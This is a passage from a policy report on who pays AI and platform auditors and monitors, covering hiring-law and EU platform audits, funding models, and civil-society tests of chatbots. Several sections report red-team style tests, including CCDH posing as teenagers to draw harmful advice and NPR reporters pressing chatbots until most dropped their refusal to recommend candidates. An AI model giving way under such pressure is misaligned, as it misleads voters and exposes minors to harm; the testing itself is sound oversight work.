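Even a published audit may leave out applicants who could change its results. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) examined all 116 public audits they knew of and found that applicants' race or sex was often missing from the data. They showed that tools' impact ratios could often fall below 0.8 once the missing applicants were taken into account. Auditors couldn't easily fill these gaps themselves. The 16 people interviewed for *Auditing Work* described great difficulty getting data from employers and the tools' vendors, and they disagreed about who counted as a legitimate auditor.

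The city did little to make up for these weaknesses. In December 2025 New York State's comptroller called its enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, where the city's own review had found one. CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* argues that the law was too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

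### The EU's platform audits

Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms and search engines to commission and pay for an audit every year. *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) reviewed the first 19 audit reports, which the companies published in late 2024. Three big accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, did 17 of the audits.

These auditors criticised their clients. KPMG counts negative overall opinions for 18 of the 19 services in the first round and 19 of the 23 in the second, although positive findings on individual obligations rose from 72% to 79%. KPMG sells these audits and so has an interest in showing that they work, but auditors who simply wanted to please their clients would not have issued so many negative opinions. A European Commission official also called the first round largely a success, according to Bertuzzi (2024).

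The more serious criticism is that the auditors reached no conclusion on the obligations where an independent opinion would have been most useful. *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025) points out that EY reached no conclusion on 14 of Facebook's obligations, including protecting minors and assessing the platform's risks to society. EY said the Commission's ongoing investigation of Facebook might turn up contrary evidence. KPMG reached no conclusion on six of TikTok's obligations.

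Under its agreement with Meta, which owns Facebook, EY also would not give "opinions of legal interpretation". The Act requires "timely" action on users' complaints. Meta defined "timely" as within 72 hours, and EY used that definition. Holznagel found no case in the Facebook audit where EY explained that one of Meta's definitions was inadequate. If chatbot audits worked the same way, a company could pass an audit of its parental warnings by defining "prompt" as within a week.

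EY, KPMG and Deloitte stated in their audit reports that they gave no opinion on the design, operation or monitoring of the platforms' algorithms. This is a bad sign for anyone who hopes the same firms will audit AI. Outsiders can't easily fill the gap, because the Knight-Georgetown Institute found that the first risk assessments and audits included too little detail about their data, metrics and methods.

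X hired a different kind of firm, FTI Consulting, and got a tougher report. FTI found X non-compliant on nine obligations, while EY found Facebook fully non-compliant on none. FTI also examined X's risk assessments despite an open investigation, and said it had seen no evidence that they were robust. X may have been less compliant than Facebook, but its report shows that paying an auditor doesn't guarantee lenient treatment. Tough auditors can still miss problems. Zornetta notes that FTI accepted that X gave researchers proper access to public data, and the Commission later fined X over that issue.

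Unlike the Gujarat experiment, the platform audits have no comparison group, so they can't show that fees caused the omissions. The auditors were applying a new law with few agreed definitions, and a careful accountant might avoid legal opinions no matter who was paying.

### How well the usual safeguards work

Disclosure is the easiest safeguard to adopt, but it did little at Enron. The company published what it paid Andersen in the spring of 2001, months before it collapsed. Investors could see that the fees were large, but not which judgements they had affected. Disclosure can also make advice more biased. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore ran an experiment in which advisers helped other people guess the value of a jar of coins. Advisers who earned more when the guesses were high exaggerated more if they had disclosed this, and the people they advised didn't discount the advice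 enough. AI auditors should still disclose their ties so that journalists and regulators can investigate them, but readers shouldn't assume that disclosure removes the conflict of interest.

Rotation rules, which force a company to change auditors after some years, didn't prevent false reports in Gujarat. An audit firm there could work for a plant for at most three years in a row, but the plant then chose the next firm. A company can also get around such a rule. Italian law made the dairy company Parmalat replace its auditor, Grant Thornton, in 1999, but Grant Thornton went on auditing a subsidiary that turned out to be at the centre of a huge fraud. The Digital Services Act allows a platform to keep the same auditor for ten years, so its limit has not yet forced any platform to change auditors.

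Cooling-off periods restrict auditors from moving between jobs at the audit firm and the audited company, or from selling the company other services. Enron's chief accounting officer, for example, had come from Andersen, its auditor. US law now bars a firm from auditing a company if one of the company's top finance executives worked on its audit at that firm in the year before the new audit began. The Digital Services Act excludes auditors who sold the platform other services in the previous 12 months. These rules remove one reason to be lenient, but auditors still have another because the company pays next year's audit fee.

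The evidence is strongest for overseeing the auditors, provided that the overseer checks their work. Gujarat's regulator could already strike off auditors who filed false reports, but the threat had little effect while nobody was repeating their measurements. Auditors became more accurate after the colleges had recently checked one of their readings, even at plants under the old system, though Duflo and colleagues call this evidence tentative.

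Financial auditing offers similar evidence. After Enron, Congress created a board to inspect the auditors of public companies. Phillip Lamoreaux found that foreign auditors open to the board's inspections were more likely to warn that a client might fail than auditors in countries that kept the inspectors out. The board has to keep secret which audits it will inspect, however. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019 after staff in its US firm used leaked lists of the audits the board planned to inspect.

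New York's hiring law had no such inspections and relied on complaints, but a job applicant can't complain about an audit that the employer never published. California's register of AI auditors will start taking reports of misconduct in 2029, but few people outside the audited company will see enough of an audit to report any.

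## Who could pay instead of the audited company

Pollution auditors in Gujarat filed far fewer false reports once a central fund paid them and factories could no longer choose them. Under the White House accord, each company still hires its own auditor. AI companies could instead pay jointly, through a voluntary fund or a compulsory fee. Alternatively, a government, an insurer or a donor could pay. Any payer will have some influence over the tester, and the table compares how each would use it.

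| Payer | Who chooses the tester | Who can stop the money | How steady it is | What it would probably leave untested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pooled fund | The fund's managers | Each company, for its own share | Lasts until big contributors quit | Harms that the contributors consider minor or off the subject |
| Compulsory fee | Whoever the law names, which could still be the audited company | Legislators and the agency that approves the budget | Fairly steady, apart from political cuts | Anything outside the law's scope |
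| Government budget | A public institute | Ministers or the legislature | Several years in Britain, sometimes weeks in the United States | Harms unrelated to security; topics that embarrass the government |
| Insurer | The insurer | The insurer, or a company that drops its cover | Usually one year at a time | Harms nobody can sue over; losses above the policy limit |
| Philanthropy | The evaluator, within what donors will support | The donor | One grant at a time | Harms that few donors worry about |

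### A fund that AI companies fill together

In a July 2025 Tech Policy Press article, Santeri Koivula and Alejandro Tlaie proposed an AI Assessment Fund. Each leading developer would contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, which mostly means data centres and chips. The fund would choose and pay the assessors. An independent nonprofit would run it with advice from industry and civil society, partly to avoid antitrust trouble when competitors pool their money. Assessors would start assessing a different company after a set period and would have a protected channel for reporting interference.

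Koivula and Tlaie put the top companies' capital spending at between $19 billion and $100 billion. At a rate of 0.05%, each company would pay between $9.5 million and $50 million, which Koivula and Tlaie compare to the average audit fee of a large listed American company.

Spending has grown a lot since then. In early 2026, Meta expected capital investments of $115 billion to $135 billion for the year, Alphabet, Google's parent company, expected $175 billion to $185 billion, and Amazon expected about $200 billion. At the same rate, Meta would owe $58 million to $68 million, Alphabet $88 million to $93 million, and Amazon $100 million, for a total of roughly $250 million a year. This estimate is too high because the plan counts only general-purpose AI and Amazon's total includes warehouses, but even half of it would be a lot of money for this field.

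For comparison, the auditing institute AVERI wanted $13 million to pay for 14 staff over two years, according to Fortune (2026). That is about $460,000 per person per year, so $125 million would employ about 270 people. Brundage and colleagues counted only a few hundred specialists in January 2026, so the fund might be able to pay for more qualified people than it could find. AVERI's costs are only a rough guide. *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI* notes that AVERI sets standards and doesn't perform audits, so it needs less computing power and fewer secure rooms than an auditor would.

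Capital spending is an awkward basis for the charge because OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing power, a cost they record mostly as an operating expense. The formula would charge Amazon heavily for building data centres and Anthropic much less for using them. A percentage of revenue, or of everything a developer spends on computing, would be fairer.

A more serious weakness of the plan is that contributors can stop paying if they dislike an assessment, even though they can't fire the assessor. If Amazon supplied $100 million of a $250 million fund, the managers would have to consider Amazon's reaction whenever they chose an assessor. Companies could reduce this problem by paying several years' contributions in advance, though the managers would still want them to renew.

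Koivula and Tlaie cite the AI Safety Fund as a precedent. The Frontier Model Forum and several philanthropists launched it in October 2023 with an initial sum of more than $10 million for research grants. The lowest-spending company in the 2025 calculation would pay about that much into the new fund every year. The Meridian Institute, an independent body, ran the AI Safety Fund at first, but the Forum later took over. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Forum could start the new fund by expanding the old one. If it does, it should hand over control at the beginning, because that will be harder once the fund has assessed a few of the Forum's members.

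The entry rules would also influence what the fund tests. Assessors would need strong security of their own and a record of red-teaming (attacking a system to find its flaws). METR or Irregular would qualify easily. A consumer group that had spent years studying parental controls might not, so the fund could end up paying for many tests of cyberattacks and no tests of the warnings sent to parents. CDT similarly warned in September 2026 that a badly designed system of outside assessment could neglect the harms that affect people most.

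### Whether opt-in fees can last

In *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse*, published by the Federation of American Scientists on September 28, 2026, Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh propose putting a federal clearinghouse between AI companies and their auditors. Companies that opted in would pay it fees. The clearinghouse would accredit audit firms against minimum standards, help fund new ones, and assign an auditor to each audit.

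Neutral assignment would stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. In the earlier example of five honest auditors, it would cut the company's chance of a favourable report from 83% to 30%. Accreditation would also make companies far less reluctant to open their files to an assigned auditor they don't know.

Garcia and Siegel Singh want private auditors under federal oversight partly because they think the Supreme Court has made it harder for federal agencies to do neutral technical work themselves. They cite decisions including *Loper Bright* (2024), which ended courts' deference to agencies' readings of unclear laws. But the clearinghouse would itself be a federal body that controls accreditation, money and assignments. An administration that wanted to help a friendly company could press the clearinghouse to send a lenient auditor. Assigning auditors at random, as in Gujarat, from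 the accredited firms without conflicts of interest would leave officials less room to do this.

The opt-in fee is the part most likely to fail. Suppose six companies split a clearinghouse's yearly cost of $60 million equally, and membership is worth $25 million, $21 million, $16 million, $14 million, $11 million and $9 million to them respectively. Each company's share is $10 million, so the company that values membership at $9 million leaves. The remaining five would then owe $12 million each, so the company that values it at $11 million leaves too. Shares keep rising and companies keep leaving until the last two face bills of $30 million each and also leave. The scheme collapses even though membership was worth $96 million to the six companies together.

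A fixed percentage, like the AI Assessment Fund's 0.05%, would prevent this spiral because no company's bill would rise when another left, though the budget would shrink. In either case, the first company to leave may well be the one that expects the worst report.

Voluntary schemes can survive if leaving is expensive. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American nuclear power companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which uses their dues to inspect their plants. Every US nuclear operator belongs to it, partly because the industry's mutual insurer requires membership and considers the institute's ratings when it sets premiums. However, the institute does not publish those ratings, and companies would probably be less willing to cooperate if it did.

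An AI clearinghouse would need similar leverage over its members. The federal government could, for example, buy AI services only from companies that had joined. This would put more pressure on a company that sells to government departments than on one that sells companion chatbots to teenagers.

### A compulsory fee and its limits

Listed companies in the United States must pay for the oversight of their auditors. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created after Enron, charges them and registered brokers an annual fee. These fees total $306 million for 2026, according to Thomson Reuters' *SEC Approves PCAOB's 2026 Budget With Major Cuts to Spending*, with companies paying $280.3 million and brokers the rest. Under the board's rules, an auditor may not sign a clean opinion on the accounts of a company whose fee is overdue, unless the company has formally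 asked to have the fee corrected.

The PCAOB's fee pays for inspecting auditors and setting their standards, but listed companies still choose and pay their own auditors. The clearinghouse would therefore change auditors' incentives more than the PCAOB does, but its funding would be less secure.

Companies can't cut off the PCAOB's funding, but officials can reduce it. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator, must approve the board's budget and fee every year, according to the SEC's *Order Approving Public Company Accounting Oversight Board Budget* (2026). The 2026 budget is $362 million, 9.4% less than the year before. CFO Dive reports that the SEC also cut the chair's pay by 52% and the other members' pay by 42%.

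The SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, defended this kind of control by saying that the fee "functions as a tax", according to King & Spalding's *SEC Approves 2026 PCAOB Budget* (2026). He has a point, since a body that could charge companies whatever it liked would have little reason to economise. But this control also lets an administration weaken inspections without changing the law. Before the SEC's vote, board member Kara Stein defended the board's pay at its budget meeting. She said that the law allows salaries comparable to the private sector's, and that this had been essential to regulating a complex profession, according to Thomson Reuters. Low pay would harm an AI regulator more, because the people it needs could work for OpenAI or Google instead.

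The general spending cuts in a 2011 budget law apply to the PCAOB, even though companies fund it, not taxpayers. It must hold back part of its budget each year. In 2026 it is holding back $20.6 million, or 5.7%, but it also gets back the $22.8 million it held back in 2025, so the law mostly delays the money.

A compulsory AI fee could start small, funding checks on auditors like those the PCAOB carries out. If a thorough audit of a large developer cost $5 million, six audits would cost $30 million a year. The companies could keep paying for those audits, and a fee raising about $6 million a year could fund other testers to repeat a random fifth of the work, as in Gujarat, though repeat checks alone may not be enough.

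Congress seems unlikely to create such a fee soon. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reported in September that the White House preferred that the industry find ways to police itself, and that few people expected quick action from Washington. Illinois is a more plausible place to begin because its audit law already identifies the developers who would pay. Unless the state broadened the law, though, the fee would fund only checks on audits of catastrophic risks.

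### What governments pay for

Britain has a public tester, the AI Security Institute, with a multi-year budget. In October 2025 the science ministry planned to give it £66 million for 2025–26 and £60 million for each of the next four years (DSIT, 2025). A flat £60 million would have bought less each year as prices and salaries rose. A year later, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promised the institute another £120 million. If the institute spends this evenly over the three financial years from April 2027, its annual budget will be £100 million.

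That would make the institute much richer than most nonprofit evaluators, and it can pay its staff without any company's money. But ministers decide its purpose. When the government renamed the AI Safety Institute in February 2025, ministers said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. A British group that wants to test whether a chatbot discourages women from starting businesses will have to look for money elsewhere.

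Public money is less secure in the United States. The federal testing centre, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), is part of the Commerce Department. In June 2026 a House committee advanced a bill to establish CAISSI in law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Authorisation would only permit the spending, and Congress would have to provide the money in a separate law. The temporary funding that US science agencies rely on runs out on December 11, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*. Evaluators can't responsibly plan a two-year study around such short-term funding.

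CAISSI's independence is also in doubt. In November, an Associated Press investigation carried in PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) found that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House wrote the accord with the six companies and would be embarrassed if a government test showed that one of them had ignored its promises. Readers of a favourable CAISSI report now have a reason to ask who saw it before they did, though this doesn't mean that anyone has changed a result.

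Some tests should never depend on a single government for funding. One example is the study of whether chatbots criticise restrictive leaders, because several of the governments concerned would prefer that it not be done.

### Insurers and the harms they can price

Koivula and Tlaie hope that insurers will eventually charge AI companies less if they pass credible outside assessments. They draw on the example of Germany's TÜV inspection bodies. After a steam boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865, killing one person, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. Because its own money was at stake, the association had a good reason to inspect them properly.

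An insurer will pay for a test that saves more in claims than it costs. Suppose a policy covers a chatbot company for up to $50 million, and the insurer estimates a 2% chance each year of paying the full amount. The expected cost is $1 million a year. If a $200,000 test leads to repairs that lower the chance to 1.5%, expected claims fall by $250,000, so the test is worth buying.

Insurers have a strong interest in detecting missing parental warnings, because a bereaved family might sue, but almost no interest in detecting whether a chatbot discourages more women than men from starting a business. None of the women would know about the difference, and even if one did, she would struggle to prove that it had harmed her.

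Policy limits also distort an insurer's incentives for very large accidents. An insurer that will pay at most $50 million loses the same amount in a $50 million accident as in a $50 billion one, so it has no financial reason to pay for tests that would only reduce losses above $50 million. Koivula and Tlaie recognise that AI's systemic risks are harder to insure than ordinary local ones, and call for clear liability laws to make companies responsible for the harm they cause. Such laws would help most with harms that a court can trace to one company.

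Insurers also need a record of past losses to set prices. Boilers were numerous and exploded often enough to provide one, but advanced AI models are few, and companies replace them within months. In late 2025, several large American insurers asked state regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some policies, which suggests they weren't yet confident they could price the risk. The biggest developers could also go without insurance and pay claims themselves, in which case no insurer could demand a test.

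### Donors and their interests

Donors already support much of the independent testing of advanced models. METR lists more than a dozen supporters, including The Audacious Project, Schmidt Sciences, the Pew Charitable Trusts and Britain's AI Security Institute. METR also earns a small part of its income by advising the European AI Office. With this many sources, it could probably lose any one smaller donor without changing its plans.

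METR takes no money from AI companies and has become stricter about donations from their employees. Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, once wrote that it was open to gifts from individual employees of AI labs if they weren't senior decision-makers and these gifts made up less than half of its funding. METR's *Why donate?* now rules out any donation by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. The new rule is clearly better, because under the old one, people whose shares would gain value from a favourable report could have supplied almost half of METR's budget.

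Other groups depend heavily on one donor. Epoch AI's *Funders* shows that Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder, gave the research group $8.5 million in April 2025 and $22.7 million in October 2026. Grants like these let an organisation hire people for several years, but they arrive irregularly, and the organisation must persuade the same few grant officers each time.

METR doesn't depend on AI companies' money, but critics still dispute its independence. Curi reported that critics had singled out some evaluators, including people at METR, for their ties to AI companies and to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement many of whose members worry about AI catastrophes. One of the lead investigators of the Hugging Face break-in is married to Paul Christiano, who joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR said that he joined after the investigation ended. Because the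 field is small, banning such connections would exclude many of the most capable people, so disclosure and a second reviewer are more practical.

Donors' interests more clearly affect which subjects get tested. METR studies whether developers are on track to lose control of AI agents, and it has found donors who care about that. No comparable group of donors funds tests of parental controls or business advice in Kiswahili. Donors who care about catastrophes aren't doing anything wrong by paying for tests of those risks, but philanthropy ends up leaving some of the same gaps as the state audit laws.

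### Free tokens and other payment in kind

An evaluator can refuse a company's money and still receive free use of its models. METR says it uses "significant free tokens" from AI companies (tokens are the fragments of text by which companies measure and bill model use). METR uses them for research and engineering as well as evaluations, so a company that withdrew them would slow work unrelated to that company. Barnes named free access as one of METR's conflicting incentives.

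How much this matters depends on what the test costs. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, 2,200 conversations of 2,000 tokens each would cost $44. Testing AI agents on long programming tasks is far more expensive. At an assumed $25 per attempt, 200 tasks with ten attempts each would cost $50,000 per model, and a thorough evaluator would want to test every new model.

Governments also accept payment in kind. Britain is spending £100 million on an AI Biosecurity Lab, and OpenAI and Anthropic will support it with up to £200 million in credits for using their models, according to HM Treasury. The credits probably cost the companies much less than that to provide, because the list price of a model includes a profit margin and a share of its development cost. The lab is separate from the AI Security Institute, which tests the same companies' models, but a minister who receives an unwelcome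 report from the institute will know that the lab could lose its credits.

Reimbursing the companies wouldn't fully remove evaluators' dependence on them, because some access isn't for sale. For its early 2026 risk report, METR needed access to internal models. To stay on good terms with the companies, it tried not to invite obvious comparisons between them on safety, although a customer choosing between two chatbots would want those comparisons. Only a law or a binding contract can secure access to internal models for an evaluator who has annoyed the company.

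Ordinary computing credits are easier to handle. A company could give them to a pooled fund, which would distribute them without telling the company who got them or why. Donors can also pay for computing directly, as Coefficient Giving did with a $600,000 grant to Epoch AI in July 2026. A monitor that tests chatbots through ordinary accounts can pay the normal price. Free credits don't cover its largest expense, which is the salaries of the people who design the questions and read the answers.

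## How consumer and civil society monitors are funded and obstructed

Besides paying its staff, a monitor may need to keep money in reserve in case a company sues. Some monitors can easily afford both, while others could close after one expensive lawsuit.

### Four monitors and their income

The table shows four organisations that tested AI systems in 2025 or 2026. Incomes are rounded and cover all of each organisation's work, of which AI testing may be a small part.

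| Monitor | Approximate yearly income | Main source | Who does the AI testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which?, a British consumer association | £100 million | Members' subscriptions | Its specialists in money, law, health and travel |
| BBC, Britain's public broadcaster | £3.8 billion from the licence fee, plus commercial income | Households that pay the licence fee | News journalists |
| AI Forensics, a Paris nonprofit | Low millions of euros | Foundations | A small team of researchers and programmers |
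| Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaigning charity | A few million dollars | Foundations and individual donors | A small research team |

In November 2025 Which? published a test of six AI tools, in which it asked them 40 questions about subjects such as pensions, flight refunds and diets. Its experts gave Perplexity the highest score, 71%, and Meta AI the lowest, 55%. One question deliberately overstated the annual allowance for an ISA, a tax-free British savings account, by asking how to invest £25,000 when the limit was £20,000. ChatGPT and Copilot missed the mistake and gave advice that could have led a saver to break the tax rules.

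A test like this is cheap for a consumer association because it already employs people who know the right answers. Subscriptions also provide a monthly income that doesn't depend on a foundation's current priorities. But subscribers in Britain pay for advice about products sold in Britain, so they have little reason to fund a test in Kiswahili. Manufacturers also pay the association to display its "Best Buy" logo on products that have done well in its tests. If it sold a chatbot company the right to use such a logo, it would have a conflict of interest much like an auditor's.

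AI Forensics specialises in collecting data automatically. In January 2026 it published an analysis of more than 20,000 images that Grok, the chatbot built into X, generated over about a week. Just over half showed people in minimal clothing, and most of those people appeared to be women. Even a well-funded organisation would struggle to do this work without programmers.

CCDH tests whether online services expose people to harm and campaigns for changes. In August 2025 its researchers posed as 13-year-olds and asked ChatGPT about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs. They then sent the same 60 prompts repeatedly through OpenAI's API and judged 53% of the 1,200 answers harmful.

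A lawsuit that costs £2 million to defend would take about 2% of the consumer association's annual income but could take most of a small nonprofit's.

### How 22 broadcasters tested AI news answers

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, worked with the BBC to organise one of the largest tests of this kind. According to the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity.

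In May and June 2025, each broadcaster asked the free versions of the assistants the same 30 news questions, and asked them to use its journalism where possible. Broadcasters that normally stop AI companies from reading their websites lifted the block during the test. Journalists then judged about 3,000 answers for accuracy, sourcing and context. They also checked whether the assistant had separated fact from opinion and whether it had added opinions of its own.

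They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. The EBU reported that 20% had major accuracy problems, such as invented details or outdated information, and that Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, mostly in sourcing. If the four assistants gave equal numbers of answers, the other three averaged about 35%. Across all four, 31% of answers had serious sourcing problems, including missing and misleading attributions.

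The broadcasters have an interest in these results because they want AI companies to credit their journalism. The BBC threatened Perplexity with legal action in June 2025 for using its content. In DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, the German broadcaster's director general, Barbara Massing, complained about the harm missing attribution does to publishers. A journalist might therefore mark a missing credit more harshly than a reader would. Whether a detail is invented is less a matter of opinion, so the 20% figure is more convincing than the 45%. The test also had no comparison group, so it can't show whether people would have got better answers from a search engine.

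Even so, few other organisations could have done this work. If each answer took a journalist 20 minutes to judge, judging them all would have taken about 1,000 hours. Repeating the test every month would need about seven full-time journalists, which is few for 22 broadcasters but most of the staff at some nonprofits.

### Wrong answers about voting

Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good (IFPG) commissioned a test of seven AI products on real voters' questions. The Dewey Square Group, a public affairs firm founded by Democratic strategists, did the research. NPR reported the results on November 2, the day before the election, and Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises them.

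In October, 13.9% of the answers to questions about how, when and where to vote were wrong or outdated. In 5.9% of answers, the error could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline. Claude gave wrong or outdated information one time in three, Copilot one time in four and ChatGPT one time in ten. The other four products, three of them Google's, averaged about 7% if each product got the same number of questions. In one case, Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones.

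Anthropic objected that IFPG had done part of its research through the programming interface (API), so some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. The objection is reasonable, because people who use Claude's website get the model with Anthropic's default instructions and any election notices the company has added, while a tester who uses the API gets it with only the instructions and tools they supply. The difference could easily matter for a question about a registration deadline, since a model that searches the web can find the current deadline and one that relies on its training data may repeat an old one.

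IFPG replied that it had separately compared Claude's API answers with its website answers and found them comparable. That comparison was internal, and how much it proves depends on its size. If IFPG looked at 100 answers from each, and the website's true error rate was 23% instead of 33%, the comparison would miss the difference about two times in three. IFPG could strengthen its case by publishing the paired answers, and Anthropic could strengthen its own by putting the same questions to its website and publishing the results.

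The dispute matters much more for Claude's ranking than for the general finding. Without Claude's results, the other six products still have an error rate of about 11%, again assuming equal numbers of questions per product.

Meta made the same objection when the news organisation Proof News tested five models on election questions through APIs in early 2024. It called the results "meaningless" because ordinary users would see something different. Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* describes one such difference. Soon after the test, Anthropic announced a US trial of a pop-up that would send Claude's users to a voting information site. CCDH's count of harmful answers to teenagers has the same weakness, because an API has no information about the user's age and no parental controls.

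AI companies' rules encourage monitors to use the API. Anthropic's consumer terms, for example, have barred people from using scripts on its services without an API key or its permission. A monitor that follows the rules must either type thousands of questions by hand or use the API, whose results the company can dismiss. The best compromise is probably to ask most of the questions through the API, repeat a random sample by hand on the website, and publish both sets of results. A safe harbour that allowed scripts on ordinary accounts would make this compromise unnecessary.

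NPR also ran its own test, in which reporters posed as three New York voters and asked five chatbots whom to vote for. All five refused at first. When the reporters said they were in a hurry or otherwise persisted, every chatbot except Gemini gave lists of candidates to the liberal and conservative voters. OpenAI said the experiment "intentionally seeks to elicit a particular response" and did not represent how most voters use ChatGPT. Anthropic said requests for voting recommendations appeared in about 0.01% of its US conversations in one week of September.

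Both companies are probably right that such conversations are rare, but NPR was testing whether the refusals held. In a close local race, it could matter if even a few hurried users got such lists. The test was small and can't show how often real voters get them.

Other election tests in 2026 produced very different figures. *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) reported a study that found nearly a third of chatbots' answers about voting incomplete or outdated. In May, Forum AI, a company that evaluates chatbots, found at least one factual error in nearly 36% of answers about elections. It also found that 90% failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026).

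These results don't necessarily conflict. An answer that gives the right election date but omits early voting is accurate but incomplete, and an accurate answer can rest on a poor source. But a company can cite the differences between the results as a reason to ignore them all. Monitors would be harder to dismiss if they agreed on a few common measures, such as the share of answers that could cause someone to lose their vote. They could then add measures for their own concerns, as the think tank ISD did for gaps between languages in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026).

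### What companies have done to their critics

AI companies have mostly responded to monitors with statements to the press. Social media companies have gone further, and their terms of service contain many of the same restrictions as those of AI companies.

In October 2020, Facebook demanded that Laura Edelson and Damon McCoy of New York University stop running the Ad Observatory. The project asked volunteers to install a browser extension that copied the political advertisements Facebook showed them. Facebook disabled the researchers' accounts in August 2021, saying that the extension collected data in breach of its terms and that a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) order required it to protect users' privacy. An FTC official publicly replied that the order didn't prevent Facebook from making exceptions for good-faith research.

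When Edelson and McCoy lost their accounts, they lost the advertising project and also their access to Facebook's advertising archive and to CrowdTangle, a tool for tracking popular posts. They said that more than two dozen other researchers and journalists had relied on this access through their project. The dispute led researchers to set up the Coalition for Independent Technology Research in 2022, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio* (2026).

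X Corp. sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) in July 2023 over its research into hate speech on the platform. According to the Knight Institute's *X Corp. v. Center for Countering Digital Hate*, X's two main complaints were that CCDH had used software to collect public posts, which X's terms prohibit, and that the research had cost X millions of dollars because advertisers left. MediaPost's *X Petitions To Revive Claims Against Hate Speech Researchers* reports that, on appeal, X has maintained that it is suing over "unlawful access to and scraping of X's data" and not over the reports.

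Charles Breyer, a federal judge in California, dismissed the case in March 2024 under the state's anti-SLAPP law, which lets courts quickly reject lawsuits that target people for speaking on public issues. "This case is about punishing the defendants for their speech," he wrote, as quoted in MediaPost's *Hate Speech Researchers Fight Musk Bid To Revive Suit*.

X's claim for lost advertising supports the judge's view, because an advertiser might leave after reading a report about posts, but not because someone collected them. A company mainly concerned about data security would be more likely to claim the cost of investigating and fixing the breach.

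The appeal court heard the case on September 30, 2026, and had not ruled by late autumn. Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group* reports that one judge questioned X's claim for contract damages, and another doubted that a nonprofit could be liable for publishing true information. Still, CCDH has spent more than three years defending itself in a case it won in the lower court.

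If the court upholds the dismissal, people who test chatbots in California will benefit too. A chatbot company could still sue a monitor for using scripts, but it would struggle to recover money it lost because customers read the results. It might recover only the cost of the computing, which was about $44 in the earlier example of 2,200 conversations about starting a business.

California's law is less useful when the company can sue elsewhere. X sued another American watchdog, Media Matters, in November 2023, after it reported that X had shown big companies' ads beside pro-Nazi posts. X said Media Matters had manipulated its test accounts to produce pairings that ordinary users would almost never see. X-related companies also sued it in Ireland and Singapore. Media Matters persuaded a judge to block the foreign cases, but in December 2025 an appeals court overturned the order because the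 group had waited too long to ask for it. By then Media Matters said it had spent millions of dollars, according to Bloomberg Law's *X Can Proceed With International Lawsuits Against Media Matters* (2025).

X's complaint about Media Matters closely resembles OpenAI's complaint about NPR, since both companies said the testers had gone looking for a bad result. That criticism is fair if a monitor implies that the result is common. Monitors can protect themselves by publishing every prompt and the number of attempts and failures, so readers can judge how common the result is.

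OpenAI has also made legal demands on nonprofits, though the known cases involve its critics, not people who test its models. In 2025, during its lawsuit with Elon Musk, it subpoenaed at least seven groups that had criticised it, including the youth-led campaign group Encode and The Midas Project, a small watchdog that tracks AI companies' promises. OpenAI demanded the groups' communications about its plan to restructure as a more conventional company, and documents about their funders. It said it wanted to know whether Musk was behind the criticism. That was a reasonable question for Encode, which had filed a brief supporting part of Musk's case, but The Midas Project said Musk had never funded it.

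Tyler Johnston, who runs The Midas Project, said that insurers refused to cover the group against lawsuits over its publications after the subpoena. A subpoena can therefore harm a small monitor even if it never leads to a claim, because a group without insurance has to be more careful about publishing criticism. A subpoena may also deter donors who want to stay anonymous.

### Visa bans and congressional subpoenas

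Governments can also put pressure on monitors. In 2023 a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives subpoenaed the Stanford Internet Observatory, a university group that studied disinformation. The subcommittee argued that such research was a form of censorship. According to the US District Court for the District of Columbia, the Observatory lost its funding and leadership under pressure from the inquiry and private lawsuits, and eventually closed.

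In May 2025, Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced visa restrictions on foreign officials who censor Americans. In December, a State Department cable extended the policy to people who held no office. It told consular staff to check whether applicants for skilled-worker visas had worked on misinformation, fact-checking, content moderation, compliance, or trust and safety, and to look for grounds to refuse those who had.

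On December 23, less than three weeks after the European Commission fined X, Rubio barred five people from the United States:

- Thierry Breton, a former European Commissioner, who had warned Musk about penalties under EU law
- Imran Ahmed, the chief executive of CCDH
- Clare Melford of the Global Disinformation Index, which had rated news sites for the risk of disinformation
- Josephine Ballon and Anna-Lena von Hodenberg of HateAid, a German nonprofit that helps victims of online abuse

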